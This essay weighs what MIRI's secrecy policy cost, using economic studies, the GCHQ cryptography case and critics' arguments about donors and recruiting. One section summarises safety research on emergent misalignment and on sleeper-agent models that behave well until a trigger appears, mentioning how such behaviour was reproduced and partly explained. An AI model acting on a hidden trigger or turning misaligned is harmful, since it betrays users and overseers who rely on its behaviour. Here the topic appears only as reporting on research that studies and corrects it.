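Nobody has measured how much follow-on work alignment research loses to secrecy, but economists have studied similar losses elsewhere. From July 1940, the United States Patent Office could order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if its disclosure might harm national defence. It issued about 11,200 such orders during the war and cancelled nearly all those still in force at the end of November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass cancellation as a natural experiment, because it meant that an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years but one from 1945 for months at most. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and filing year, and tested whether the difference in later citations depended on how long the secrecy lasted.

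Among inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable open ones to receive any citation by 1979, although this estimate is only weakly significant. The secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He also found none in firms' citations of their own patents, which makes sense because a firm knows about its own inventions.

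Most of the loss was temporary. The patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by inventions filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on invention, after which people returned to the ideas.

There was no detectable effect among the government's research contractors, or in the full sample. Contractors could ask permission to disclose a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers, which may be why their work did not measurably suffer. This mildly supports MIRI's idea of sharing some findings with selected groups, but contractors differed from other inventors in many ways.

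The study has other limits. American patents did not carry formal citations until February 1947, so Gross could not count earlier follow-on work. The secrecy orders also suspended patent rights and could keep a product off the market, so lost information may explain only part of the effect. Gross could not establish whether total invention fell, because the technical fields with the highest rates of secrecy were growing quickly before and after the war.

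Restrictions can discourage follow-on work even when the science is public. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two technologies for genetically engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. The papers describing these mice were public, but academics who wanted to work with the mice needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont each year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared the affected mice with mice made by other methods, for which access had not changed.

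The study covered 2,171 mice and followed citations to the paper that introduced each one, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) report in their working paper that the agreements affected about a tenth of the mice. Follow-on research on the affected mice increased significantly, and most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had never cited that mouse before. The citing papers also contained more keywords not previously associated with the mouse, which suggests that they took the research in new directions. The agreements did not reduce the creation of new mice.

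To judge what outsiders would lose, Soares looked at the people who were already reading MIRI's papers and saw that they were getting little from them. But when access to the mice improved, most of the gain came from people who had not been using them at all, and Soares could not have learned much about such people from conversations with existing readers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a laboratory can use an engineered mouse immediately but not an early idea about optimisation.

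The 2009 version also contains a simple model of when openness pays. Research has two stages, each of which succeeds with probability *p* and costs a wage *w*, and success at both produces something worth *V*. Openness transfers an amount ψ from the first researcher to the second, but it also raises *A*(ψ), the probability of finding someone able to carry out the second stage. The first stage is then worth the following to the person who pays for it:

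*pA*(ψ)(*pV* − ψ − *w*) − *w*

More openness raises *A*(ψ) but lowers the amount in brackets. A company that hopes to sell the final product has to weigh these effects. A nonprofit with no product loses little if someone else collects the reward, so in this model it should mostly want to find the best successor. MIRI therefore needed a reason from outside the model to withhold a finished result, and the most serious one it gave was the possible danger to the public.

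### When early sharing narrows the search

Sharing has costs too, especially when researchers share unfinished work. For *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week programming contest with 733 participants. Participants wrote programs to identify the gene segments that make up a large set of genetic sequences, a task that came from researchers at Harvard Medical School. An automated system scored each program for accuracy and speed.

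Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group could see nobody else's code until the contest ended. Another could see every submission as soon as it came in. The third worked privately for a week and then shared everything.

| | Shared only at the end | Shared after one week | Shared immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
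| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

With immediate sharing, fewer people took part, and those who did reported working about 10 hours rather than 14. They also tried fewer approaches. Yet they produced the best program by a wide margin, largely because they could see what worked and improve on it. Of the 33 people who submitted something, 30 had looked at other people's code, opening an average of 34 programs each.

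Part of the drop in effort came from the prizes. Every group had $1,000 a week in prize money, but when sharing was immediate, half went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, and they warn that the better performance under immediate sharing may not hold elsewhere. They are more confident that early sharing makes reuse easier but weakens incentives and narrows the search.

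This could partly support MIRI's position. Alignment research had no settled method in 2018, so converging too early might have meant missing the right one. The contest participants could see from the scores which programs were worth copying. Deconfusion research has no equivalent score, so researchers who shared everything might have converged on the most persuasive idea. Soares's preference for working in isolation makes more sense given that risk.

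But all three groups in the contest eventually disclosed their work. The group that worked privately produced 27 approaches that anyone could then compare and combine. A closed organisation that explores an unusual direction adds similar variety to a field only if others learn what it found. The experiment supports delaying disclosure in some circumstances, but it did not test permanent secrecy.

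### When someone else finds it anyway

Public-key cryptography was a secret result that outsiders later found for themselves. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. He got the idea partly from a wartime Bell Telephone report about scrambling speech, but couldn't find a practical mathematical method.

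In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a way for people to send encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and makes the product *N* public. To send a message, written as a number *m*, the sender calculates the remainder when *m* to the power *N* is divided by *N*. Anyone who knows the two primes can reverse this calculation, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover large primes from their product. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

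GCHQ kept all of this secret. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method of key agreement in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a more general version of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not publicly acknowledge its earlier work until 1997.

Outsiders thus went without Cocks's method for about four years, even though GCHQ kept its own version secret for more than twenty. This suggests that withholding a result may do little harm if other people are close to finding it. Secrecy may also achieve little in such cases, since GCHQ could not stop the idea from spreading once academics had it. But the outsiders had to repeat the work, and the large public field of research that followed grew from their papers.

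The case also shows the value of a newcomer. Ellis's colleagues had known about his problem for three years when Cocks heard of it and soon solved it. Because the work was secret, only people GCHQ had already hired could build on it.

Rediscovery may not usually be this quick. People know about GCHQ's result partly because academics found it again, which left the agency little reason not to claim credit. A secret idea that nobody rediscovered might still be secret, so the known cases make rediscovery look more common than it is. Cryptography also had obvious uses for banks and computer networks, which gave outsiders a reason to work on it. Few people outside MIRI had a comparable reason to work on tiling agents.

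### An open chain of safety research

Research on emergent misalignment shows how quickly others can build on work when everything is open. Even in the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues adapted their coding examples from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, about models that behave well until a particular trigger appears.

Betley and colleagues published their paper in February 2025. By June, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They found it in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough for almost any laboratory to study, and they released their models and data.

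OpenAI's researchers published their own follow-up in the same month. They found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly affected whether the model showed emergent misalignment. The pattern was associated with morally dubious characters in the model's training text. They also reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore good behaviour. Only OpenAI's staff could have examined GPT-4o in this way, but they were investigating a question raised by a paper from outside the company.

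The later finding that stopping training earlier usually prevents the problem came from the same line of work. In little more than a year, groups that didn't need to coordinate with one another had gone from a surprising observation to simpler experiments, a partial explanation and possible remedies. Some of their work overlapped, so openness did not eliminate duplication. The topic was also unusually easy to take up because the experiments were cheap and the result was striking. A conceptual paper from MIRI would probably not have produced anything like this response, but a finding about a current AI model might.

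### What AI companies publish

Many findings about current models now come from AI companies, which often have commercial reasons for secrecy. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Readers could not tell how much each reason had contributed. Anthropic made a clearer distinction that month in a statement of its views on AI safety. It said that it shared safety research but generally did not publish research aimed at making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

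Google DeepMind had long been known for publishing freely. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. The newspaper's sources were current and former staff, most of them anonymous. One said DeepMind had stopped the release of research that compared Google's Gemini model unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. Another said the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might seem hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security vulnerabilities and said it regularly published them under a policy of responsible disclosure.

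These accounts are difficult to verify, and DeepMind kept publishing safety research. That same month it released a paper of well over a hundred pages on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence. But if the staff accounts are accurate, a paper's relevance to safety did not exempt it from commercial review. Papers describing a weakness in the company's own model or a competitor's would be the most likely to cause trouble, and they are also among the most useful to other safety researchers.

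Even a fixed delay can matter in a fast-moving area. The first major extensions of the emergent misalignment paper came out about four months after the original. By then, other groups had reproduced the result in small models and begun to explain it. With a six-month embargo, nobody outside Betley and colleagues' team would yet have seen the finding.

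## What secrecy costs in outside contributors, recruits and public debate

Besides building on finished results, outside researchers can contribute to work under way as collaborators, critics, visitors or future employees. An organisation that keeps its work secret can therefore lose useful help even with ideas that are still too raw for others to build on.

John Maxwell, a reader, offered such help in a comment under Bensinger's post. He noticed that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought that the two had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself unnecessarily. Conceptual arguments often go wrong in this way, and an outsider could raise the point only because Soares had described the research in outline. But Maxwell could not check whether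 anything in MIRI's private work depended on the ambiguity, and nobody in the thread took up his point.

### How a field attracts people

Larks, the reviewer who declined to donate to MIRI over the policy, had a simple model of how AI safety succeeds. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract new people. They then solve some of those problems, which attracts more people because success brings credibility and prestige, and the cycle repeats. On this model, an organisation that hides its best work makes the whole field look unproductive and puts off people who might have joined it.

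Larks also complained that the field's growth had brought a lot of weak papers, and that enough of them might put good researchers off. Withholding strong work makes this worse. If ten of a field's hundred papers are excellent and five of those stay unpublished, the excellent share of the published papers drops from 10 per cent to about 5.

Donald Hobson, another commenter on Bensinger's post, worried about the effect of secrecy on future researchers. He argued that if advanced AI was some way off, many of the people who would make the breakthroughs had yet to enter the field. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would read its existing work to find out whether they were suited to it, and would arrive having already thought along the right lines for years. Hobson suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would not need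 a formal paper.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) left outreach to the many people already doing it, among whom he counted researchers who chose technical problems partly to draw others in. This division of labour is sensible up to a point, but a paper on making current systems safer mostly attracts people to that kind of problem, and hardly anyone outside MIRI was promoting the kind MIRI worked on.

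MIRI still advertised some of its research problems. *Embedded Agency*, which Larks found very intuitive, came out in the same year as the nondisclosure policy. In terms of Larks's model, MIRI kept publishing problems but would now publish few solutions.

Nobody has shown that the policy reduced the number of people entering AI safety, and the field kept growing. If the policy had any effect, it probably changed how many newcomers chose MIRI's kind of research.

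### Whether the critics contradict themselves

Pace teased Larks for suggesting in one paragraph that MIRI might have no good research and complaining in the next that it was hiding the best research. But the two fears are compatible, because Larks did not know which was true.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a probability *q* that the hidden research is good. The expected cost of secrecy to the field is then

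*qH* + (1 − *q*)*W*

where *H* is what the field loses by not seeing good research, and *W* is what it loses if talented people waste years that outside criticism might have saved. Only one of these losses can occur for a given piece of research, but both belong in the estimate. An outsider who becomes more confident in MIRI has less reason to fear waste and more reason to regret the silence. The field also looks unproductive in both cases, since outsiders see nothing either way.

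Sabien's later assessment of the 2020 and 2021 research push suggests that the fear of waste was the more accurate one for those years. Openness might not have prevented that waste, since MIRI had already carried on despite Christiano's and Dai's doubts.

### Recruiting people who cannot read the research

Of the costs that MIRI conceded in 2018, it promised to work on only one, the damage to recruiting. It relied on workshops, internships and direct contact. Its main partner was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, which ran some programmes specifically to steer promising people towards MIRI. In 2021 a reader suggested that CFAR had become about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI. Someone closer to the organisation replied that this had been true for the previous few years but no longer was.

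Staff also took questions. Buck Shlegeris did so publicly on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. Despite the complaints about secrecy, Larks said MIRI had been very generous with its time. Pace had the impression that MIRI still talked to researchers elsewhere about as much as it had before the policy, which was never much. He described the conversations as interesting but confusing, both before and after.

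Although MIRI kept its research private, it was willing to let people examine its hiring in public. In early 2020 its newsletter linked to a first-hand review by Arthur Milchior, a logician who had been through both MIRI's application process and an AIRCS (AI Risk for Computer Scientists) workshop. The newsletter also linked to his follow-up discussion with MIRI and CFAR staff.

Candidates who meet the staff can learn how they think and whether they would be good colleagues. But they learn little about whether the hidden research is any good, which is what someone giving up another career most needs to know. Workshops also reach fewer people than papers do. As with the engineered mice, newcomers may gain the most from access, and MIRI could hardly invite people it had never heard of.

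### Keeping public debate going

Pace raised a separate worry in his 2019 reply to Larks. He wrote that most people concerned with existential risk had noticed the good reasons for secrecy but had made no plans to keep public debate working once they stopped saying what they thought. He wasn't sure whether they had missed the problem or were too busy. He expected the silence to damage long-term coordination and lead to fewer "surprisingly good things", though he admitted that he did not yet have anything clearer to say.

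He said, for example, that he relied heavily on MIRI's yearly reports and its few explicit results to judge how its research was progressing. Without them, he would have to plan as though that part of MIRI did not exist, and might learn after five years that its researchers had gradually realised the work was doomed.

Secrecy also makes it hard to debate forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In a 2019 post, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor described an unnamed organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague called this a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it. One reader guessed that she meant MIRI. Another objected to using words like "lie" or "scam" for an honest forecast that might be biased. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity,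 thought it unreasonable to expect people to discuss strategy openly when a technology has both helpful and harmful uses.

Anyone working on AI safety needs some view about timing to plan. The forecast may have been honest and even correct, but outsiders had to accept or ignore it without seeing the argument for it.

MIRI later moved somewhat towards Pace's position. When it released a document that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had drafted in 2017, a staff member said MIRI now thought good outcomes were more likely if the wider community had more candid conversations. Staff had wanted to release the document for years but had never produced a revision they liked, so the delay had little to do with any danger in publishing it.

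By 2024 MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research, aiming to persuade major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. A staff member admitted that MIRI had been bad at communicating its research, partly because it deliberately kept that research secret, but added that what MIRI now needed to explain was far from the research frontier. For instance, reporters often ask why people can't just unplug a dangerous AI, and MIRI can answer that without revealing any unpublished results.

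That reply is fair for debate with the general public but weaker for debate among specialists, the people Pace had to coordinate with.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Secrecy can also isolate an organisation's own researchers from one another. Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021) that MIRI became very secretive about research towards the end of her time there. She and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to go to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. She also said she was discouraged from writing a blog post about when AI would be developed.

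In *Occupational Infohazards*, a follow-up that December, Taylor named the executive as Soares. She wrote that people constantly encouraged her to consider the harm publishing might do, but not the good it might do or the harm of concealment. In her view, MIRI put secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace. She also argued that staff and donors could not judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was also secret.

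This is one person's testimony about events some four years earlier, and it describes MIRI before the November 2018 announcement. Larks believed that secret research at that stage would mostly add to the public programme.

Soares replied in October that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood on a few points. After the December post, he gave his own account of the rule about colleagues. He said various researchers had wanted to do closed work, and there was a long discussion about whether each project could also keep its list of participants private. He remembered trying to get everyone back to research by saying something like "come to me if you're having trouble". Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the policy from her superiors at a meeting. She said she had complained about it and thought MIRI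 might then have changed it. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered it.

Taylor also wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available. Soares said he had meant only that nobody could rule this out. Taylor added his correction to her post but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time. One commenter found so many misunderstandings like this that he would consider any paraphrase by Taylor more likely wrong than right.

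Taylor also believed that the secrecy contributed to a severe mental health crisis she had in October 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed the influence of a particular social circle instead, and she disputed his explanation at length. An outsider cannot determine who is right, and the case for or against the research rules does not depend on the answer.

Several readers thought the rules sounded normal. Military and intelligence organisations routinely tell even trusted staff only what they need to know, because anyone can slip up. If each person who knows a secret has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 per cent with four people and 33 per cent with twenty. But by the same arithmetic, a larger group is more likely to spot a flaw. Whether to compartmentalise depends on whether a leak or an undetected mistake would do more damage.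 Compartmentalisation apparently kept a useful correction from reaching Bothe, one of the German physicists working on graphite.

Taylor had a better objection to this rule. It concealed only who was on a secret project, which would tell an outsider almost nothing about how to build AI. MIRI could have let people say they were working on something secret without saying what. She also inferred that the real motive might be to control researchers by isolating them, which is much more speculative. One would also expect a clumsy rule from an organisation that was new to keeping secrets.

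If her account is right, it weakens Soares's 2018 argument that closed research let people explore ideas freely with colleagues, because researchers can't do that if they aren't allowed to ask what their colleagues are working on. MIRI may have dropped the rule by 2018, but outsiders had no way of knowing.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who received MIRI funding as a research associate but did not know its secrets, said the internal policy concerned her more than anything else in Taylor's first post. She accepted that some secrets might be justified, but thought it extreme to make people go through an executive on the grounds that even a project's existence was too dangerous to mention. She wanted MIRI to be more open about its management and high-level plans, though not necessarily about technical work, so that its supporters would at least know such rules existed.

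Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal rules for handling dangerous information. It conceded that secrecy can hurt productivity, but argued that two organisations can speak more freely when each knows what the other may share, and with whom. An organisation can publish rules like these without revealing the research they protect.

### A later team's estimate of the risk

The same difficulty came up several years later in a small team that worked with Soares. In the discussion under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), Kwa, a member of the team, explained that it had kept its work from other alignment researchers because it feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread through them to OpenAI and speed up capabilities research there.

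Kwa put the chance that this way of thinking was useful at 15 per cent. If it was, he gave it a 15 per cent chance of spreading if the team was careful, and 50 per cent if the team talked to lots of people without publishing. Talking widely would therefore have raised the total risk from about 2 per cent to 7.5 per cent, an increase of about 5 percentage points. Earlier he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45 per cent, which makes the increase about 16 points. He stressed that all the numbers were very rough, and that it is hard to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance in such cases.

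Kwa concluded that the team had too little evidence for its fears and should have shared more. He had wanted the project to become less private once it had concrete research directions, because the team could then get feedback on them without sharing anything more general.

Soares replied that, under the agreement he had made, team members' privacy obligations were to their leader, Vivek Hebbar, and subject to Hebbar's judgement, not to Soares. He had tried to tell the whole team this several times, perhaps without success. The team may therefore have been more secretive than anyone required. In the 2021 discussion of Taylor's post, a commenter similarly suggested that many MIRI researchers found it easier to say nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to say.

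## Can donors judge work they cannot read?

Someone thinking of joining MIRI could meet its researchers, but most donors knew it only through its publications and yearly reports. The 2018 nondisclosure policy therefore left donors with much less information for judging its work.

### How Larks compared charities

The reviewer Larks published a comparison of AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021, which aimed to judge what each had produced that year relative to its budget. Larks likened the job to GiveWell's evaluation of global health charities and to the work of a securities analyst. Other donors knew about the comparison. The blog Slate Star Codex listed it after GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators in *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019*.

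Larks looked mainly at papers, because they are much easier to measure than outreach. But Larks did not generally check the proofs in them, and trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. Publication still showed Larks what an organisation was working on and how much it was producing, and it gave better-qualified readers a chance to object. Larks recalled several occasions when someone had argued persuasively that work Larks respected was very bad, and had learnt of these opinions only by chance. Donors who rely on other readers in this way lose that check when research is kept secret.

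Larks also argued that because new organisations have no track record, they should get their money from people who know them well. As they mature and their quality becomes easier to verify, they can raise money from more donors with less expertise, much as a start-up eventually sells shares to the public. MIRI was founded in 2000, so by 2018 it should have been well into the second stage, but the new policy meant that donors once again needed inside knowledge to judge it.

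This was not a hostile reviewer. Larks had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends there and admired its research.

### The dilemma

In a comparison published in December 2018, a month after the announcement, Larks called the situation "very awkward". Larks did not want donors to push researchers into publishing too early, and argued that researchers who had to disclose everything might sensibly avoid any topic that could prove dangerous, just as people in business no longer put sensitive information in emails. Larks also argued that if saving the world required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and it was not clear that anybody was much better placed than MIRI.

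But Larks listed three other reasons an organisation might publish nothing: it has failed to produce anything publishable, its staff enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they have exciting secrets, or it is doing something bad and doesn't want to get caught. Self-deception may be the hardest for a donor to detect, because a researcher who sincerely overrates a secret result will answer any question about it honestly and confidently. In 2019 Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. This is some evidence against fraud but very little against self-deception.

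A donor who gives money to anyone who claims to have an important secret will eventually fund a charlatan. But donors who refuse to fund secret work reward researchers for revealing results that may be dangerous. Larks could not find a policy that avoided both problems, and wondered whether it was wise to publicise that someone else was doing secret research.

Waiting does not necessarily help either. Larks knew of at least one case from 2010 in which MIRI decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as Larks knew, MIRI never released it, and perhaps everyone had forgotten it. If so, donors from that period never found out whether they had paid for something valuable.

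Larks considered a few ways donors might gain confidence in work they cannot read. They could trust researchers of impeccable moral character whose moral code they understood, but Larks did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met this standard. Insider donors might vouch for the work. Or employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous results secret. Such leaks could expose fraud, but they would not reveal that an honest team was making no progress, because its employees would have no wrongdoing to report.

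### The decision

Larks printed the final verdicts in rot13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In the decoded passage, Larks explains having given to MIRI for many years because its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but being unable to do so "in good faith" that year, given the lack of disclosure.

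The passage also gives a financial reason. MIRI already had a larger budget than any other organisation in the comparison, except perhaps the Future of Humanity Institute. It expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019 and had enough reserves for about a year and a half. Larks thought that a year's reserves were usually plenty, and that larger reserves could increase the risk of a charity "going rogue" because it would no longer need to convince donors of its value. Secrecy was the main reason for the decision, but Larks might have given MIRI less that year anyway.

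Larks gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank. Larks also planned to start rewarding individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Paying afterwards removes much of the donor's uncertainty, but a researcher can't collect the reward for a secret result without revealing it.

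In December 2019 Larks reported no significant change of opinion and again declined to donate, in almost the same words as before. MIRI spent about $3.75 million in 2018 and $6 million in 2019, so losing this donor evidently did not stop it from growing.

### What silence tells a donor

An example with invented numbers can help show how much a donor should infer from silence. In the example, 500 of 1,000 research organisations are productive, 400 are unproductive but acting in good faith, and 100 are acting in bad faith. Before learning anything about one of them, a donor should give it a 0.5 chance of being productive.

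If all of them follow a normal policy of openness, a productive organisation will still sometimes have nothing to show for a year's work. Let the probability of a silent year be 0.1 for a productive organisation, 0.7 for an unproductive one and 0.9 for one in bad faith. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a silent organisation is productive is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.05 / 0.42 ≈ 0.12

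An open organisation that publishes nothing should therefore worry its donors a great deal.

An organisation with a secrecy policy is silent whether or not it is productive. The probability of silence is 1 in both cases, so the donor's estimate stays at 0.5. On these assumptions, MIRI's silence after 2018 was not evidence of failure, because MIRI had announced it in advance.

The donor also can't get evidence that an organisation is productive. In the open case, an organisation that published would have a 0.78 chance of being productive, so a donor could pick out the better ones. Under the nondisclosure policy, the estimate stays at 0.5 however many years pass without a publication. Donors who supported MIRI's failed research push of 2020 and 2021 were in roughly this position.

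But organisations choose whether to adopt such a policy, and their choice is evidence about them. If 5 per cent of the productive organisations, 20 per cent of the unproductive ones and 50 per cent of those in bad faith adopt one, that makes 25, 80 and 50 organisations. Only 25 of these 155 are productive, so a donor who knows only that an organisation has chosen secrecy should lower the estimated probability that it is productive from 0.5 to about 0.16.

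| Organisations | Productive | Unproductive in good faith | Bad faith | Chance of being productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Open, and publish something this year | 450 | 120 | 10 | 0.78 |
| Open, and publish nothing this year | 50 | 280 | 90 | 0.12 |
| All, if everyone had to be secret | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Choose secrecy | 25 | 80 | 50 | 0.16 |

The result depends heavily on the three adoption rates. Productive organisations may be less willing to adopt secrecy because they have more to lose. Most of the drawbacks that Soares conceded in 2018, such as lost recruits and donations, fall hardest on an organisation whose results would have impressed people. But a productive organisation is also more likely to have found something dangerous. If more than 26 per cent of the productive organisations in the example adopted secrecy, secrecy would count slightly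 in an organisation's favour. MIRI's supporters could reasonably argue that dangerous insights are common enough in its kind of research to make a rate above 26 per cent the more realistic assumption.

### How adverse selection makes the problem worse

The secret organisations in the example are worse than the field as a whole because of adverse selection, which can occur without anyone intending it. Secrecy suits organisations with nothing to show better than it suits others, so they are more likely to choose it.

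Donors can accelerate the process by funding secret organisations as readily as open ones, which makes secrecy an easy way to avoid scrutiny. If, for example, 90 per cent of bad-faith organisations and 40 per cent of unproductive ones now operate in secret, while productive ones behave as before, the chance that a secret organisation is productive falls from 0.16 to 0.09. Donors who notice this will want to stop funding secret organisations altogether.

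The other half of Larks's dilemma is that if donors do stop funding organisations that keep their research secret, they also cut off the 25 productive ones that may have had a good reason for secrecy. Those organisations must then manage without the money or publish results they think are dangerous.

A donor may still want to risk funding secret work if it is unusually valuable. A donor who cares only about funding productive organisations might have to choose between one that has published this year, with a 0.78 chance of being productive, and one that has chosen secrecy, with a 0.16 chance. The secret organisation is the better choice only if its work, when productive, does nearly five times as much good. If choosing secrecy is not a bad sign and the estimate remains at 0.5, its work needs to do only about one and a half times as much good. Larks regarded MIRI's work as hard to replace,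 which is a reason to value it more highly than an ordinary paper.

Donors knew something about MIRI, which had a long public history. The main replies to Larks were about how much donors could learn from that history.

### Trusting the people

Ben Pace thought people should donate to MIRI both before and after the policy. He trusted its outlook because he had read the philosophy behind its research and because it had recognized early that AI might be an existential risk. He therefore expected it to be sensible in areas he understood less well. He had always judged MIRI by whether its leaders thought clearly, and he did not personally worry that they would abuse secrecy.

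He also thought it unlikely that MIRI was covering up a lack of results, because it had been just as careful about releasing real ones. His main example was its delay in releasing logical induction.

This is good evidence about MIRI's motives. An organisation that hesitated to publish a real result in 2016 was probably sincere about its reasons for secrecy in 2018, even though caution explains only part of the logical induction delay. In terms of the example, Pace's argument raises our estimate of how often productive organisations would choose secrecy, which makes the choice less suspicious. But it can't show that MIRI was productive after 2018, because a team that is careful with good results may be equally careful with worthless ones.

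Ruling out bad faith completely would also help a donor less than one might expect. In the example, it would raise the chance that a secret organisation is productive only from 0.16 to 0.24, because most of the secret organisations that waste money are honest. Larks wrote about charlatans and the risk of abuse, but honest failure was probably the greater danger with MIRI, as its failed research push suggests.

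Pace could answer that clear thinkers are also more likely to succeed. This is surely true to some extent, but someone can be right that a problem exists and still be unable to solve it. Larks, who had a background in institutional investment, distrusted this style of judgement more generally. In the 2019 comparison, Larks wrote that many people who allocate money in the San Francisco Bay Area seem to look for someone really clever who "gets it". Larks saw some merit in this but gave much more weight to past results, because donors who judge people tend to favour skilled talkers and members of their own social circle.

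Larks and Pace also disagreed about MIRI's report that its progress in 2019 had been slower than expected. Larks gave the report little weight, arguing that organisations' accounts of themselves mostly reflect how optimistic or promotional they are. Pace replied that a gloomy report was hardly promotional, and that he thought MIRI cared about saying things that were literally true. Admitting slow progress makes an organisation more believable, but a donor still can't tell from the admission whether the project is late or hopeless.

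Pace's confidence also came largely from MIRI's published work, including *Embedded Agency*. Someone who first heard of MIRI after several years of secrecy would have fewer recent publications on which to base the same trust.

### Judging the public part

Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded, replied to Larks in a personal capacity. She thought it fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but did not see why a secrecy policy should disqualify it, since donors can still assess the public work. She compared secrecy to a charity's management overhead, the money it spends on running itself. All else being equal, donors would prefer less overhead, but a charity with high overhead may do more good per dollar than one with low overhead.

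Under her rule, the donor counts the hidden research as worth nothing and compares the public research with the whole budget. If a fraction *h* of the budget goes on hidden work, the public work has to be 1/(1 − *h*) times as good per dollar to compete with that of a fully open organisation. It must be 1.25 times as good when *h* is 20 per cent and five times as good when *h* is 80 per cent.

Larks's own method was very similar, since it compared published output with total spending. By that measure MIRI did badly in 2018, when Larks found that it had published essentially nothing apart from a few pieces such as *Embedded Agency*. It had more published work in 2019. Larks called the paper on mesa-optimisation excellent, and also reviewed a paper by Kosoy about an algorithm that gets occasional help from a human to avoid irreversible mistakes. A donor following Kosoy's rule would have asked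 whether these papers and MIRI's other public work were worth $6 million. Larks instead said the reason for not donating was the lack of disclosure, which Kosoy rightly treated as a different objection from poor value.

The comparison with overhead works less well for an organisation that is mostly secret. Accountants and managers support a charity's visible work, so a donor can judge them indirectly by its results. MIRI's private research was the main thing MIRI wanted donors to fund, not support for its public papers. Under Kosoy's rule, donors value that research at nothing. The rule also assumes that the research does no harm, which donors can't check.

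Her rule also does not remove the dilemma, because if donors give no credit for hidden results, an organisation that wants more money still has a reason to reveal them. But the rule does give donors a cautious minimum to judge by. If the public work alone justifies a donation, they can give without deciding whether to believe in the rest.

### Donors who accept long odds

In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the last several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested that MIRI could at least give each project's general type, the hours spent on it, whether it was still running, and any effects MIRI could point to. The reader thought withholding this information might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but was a poor strategy for raising money from the public.

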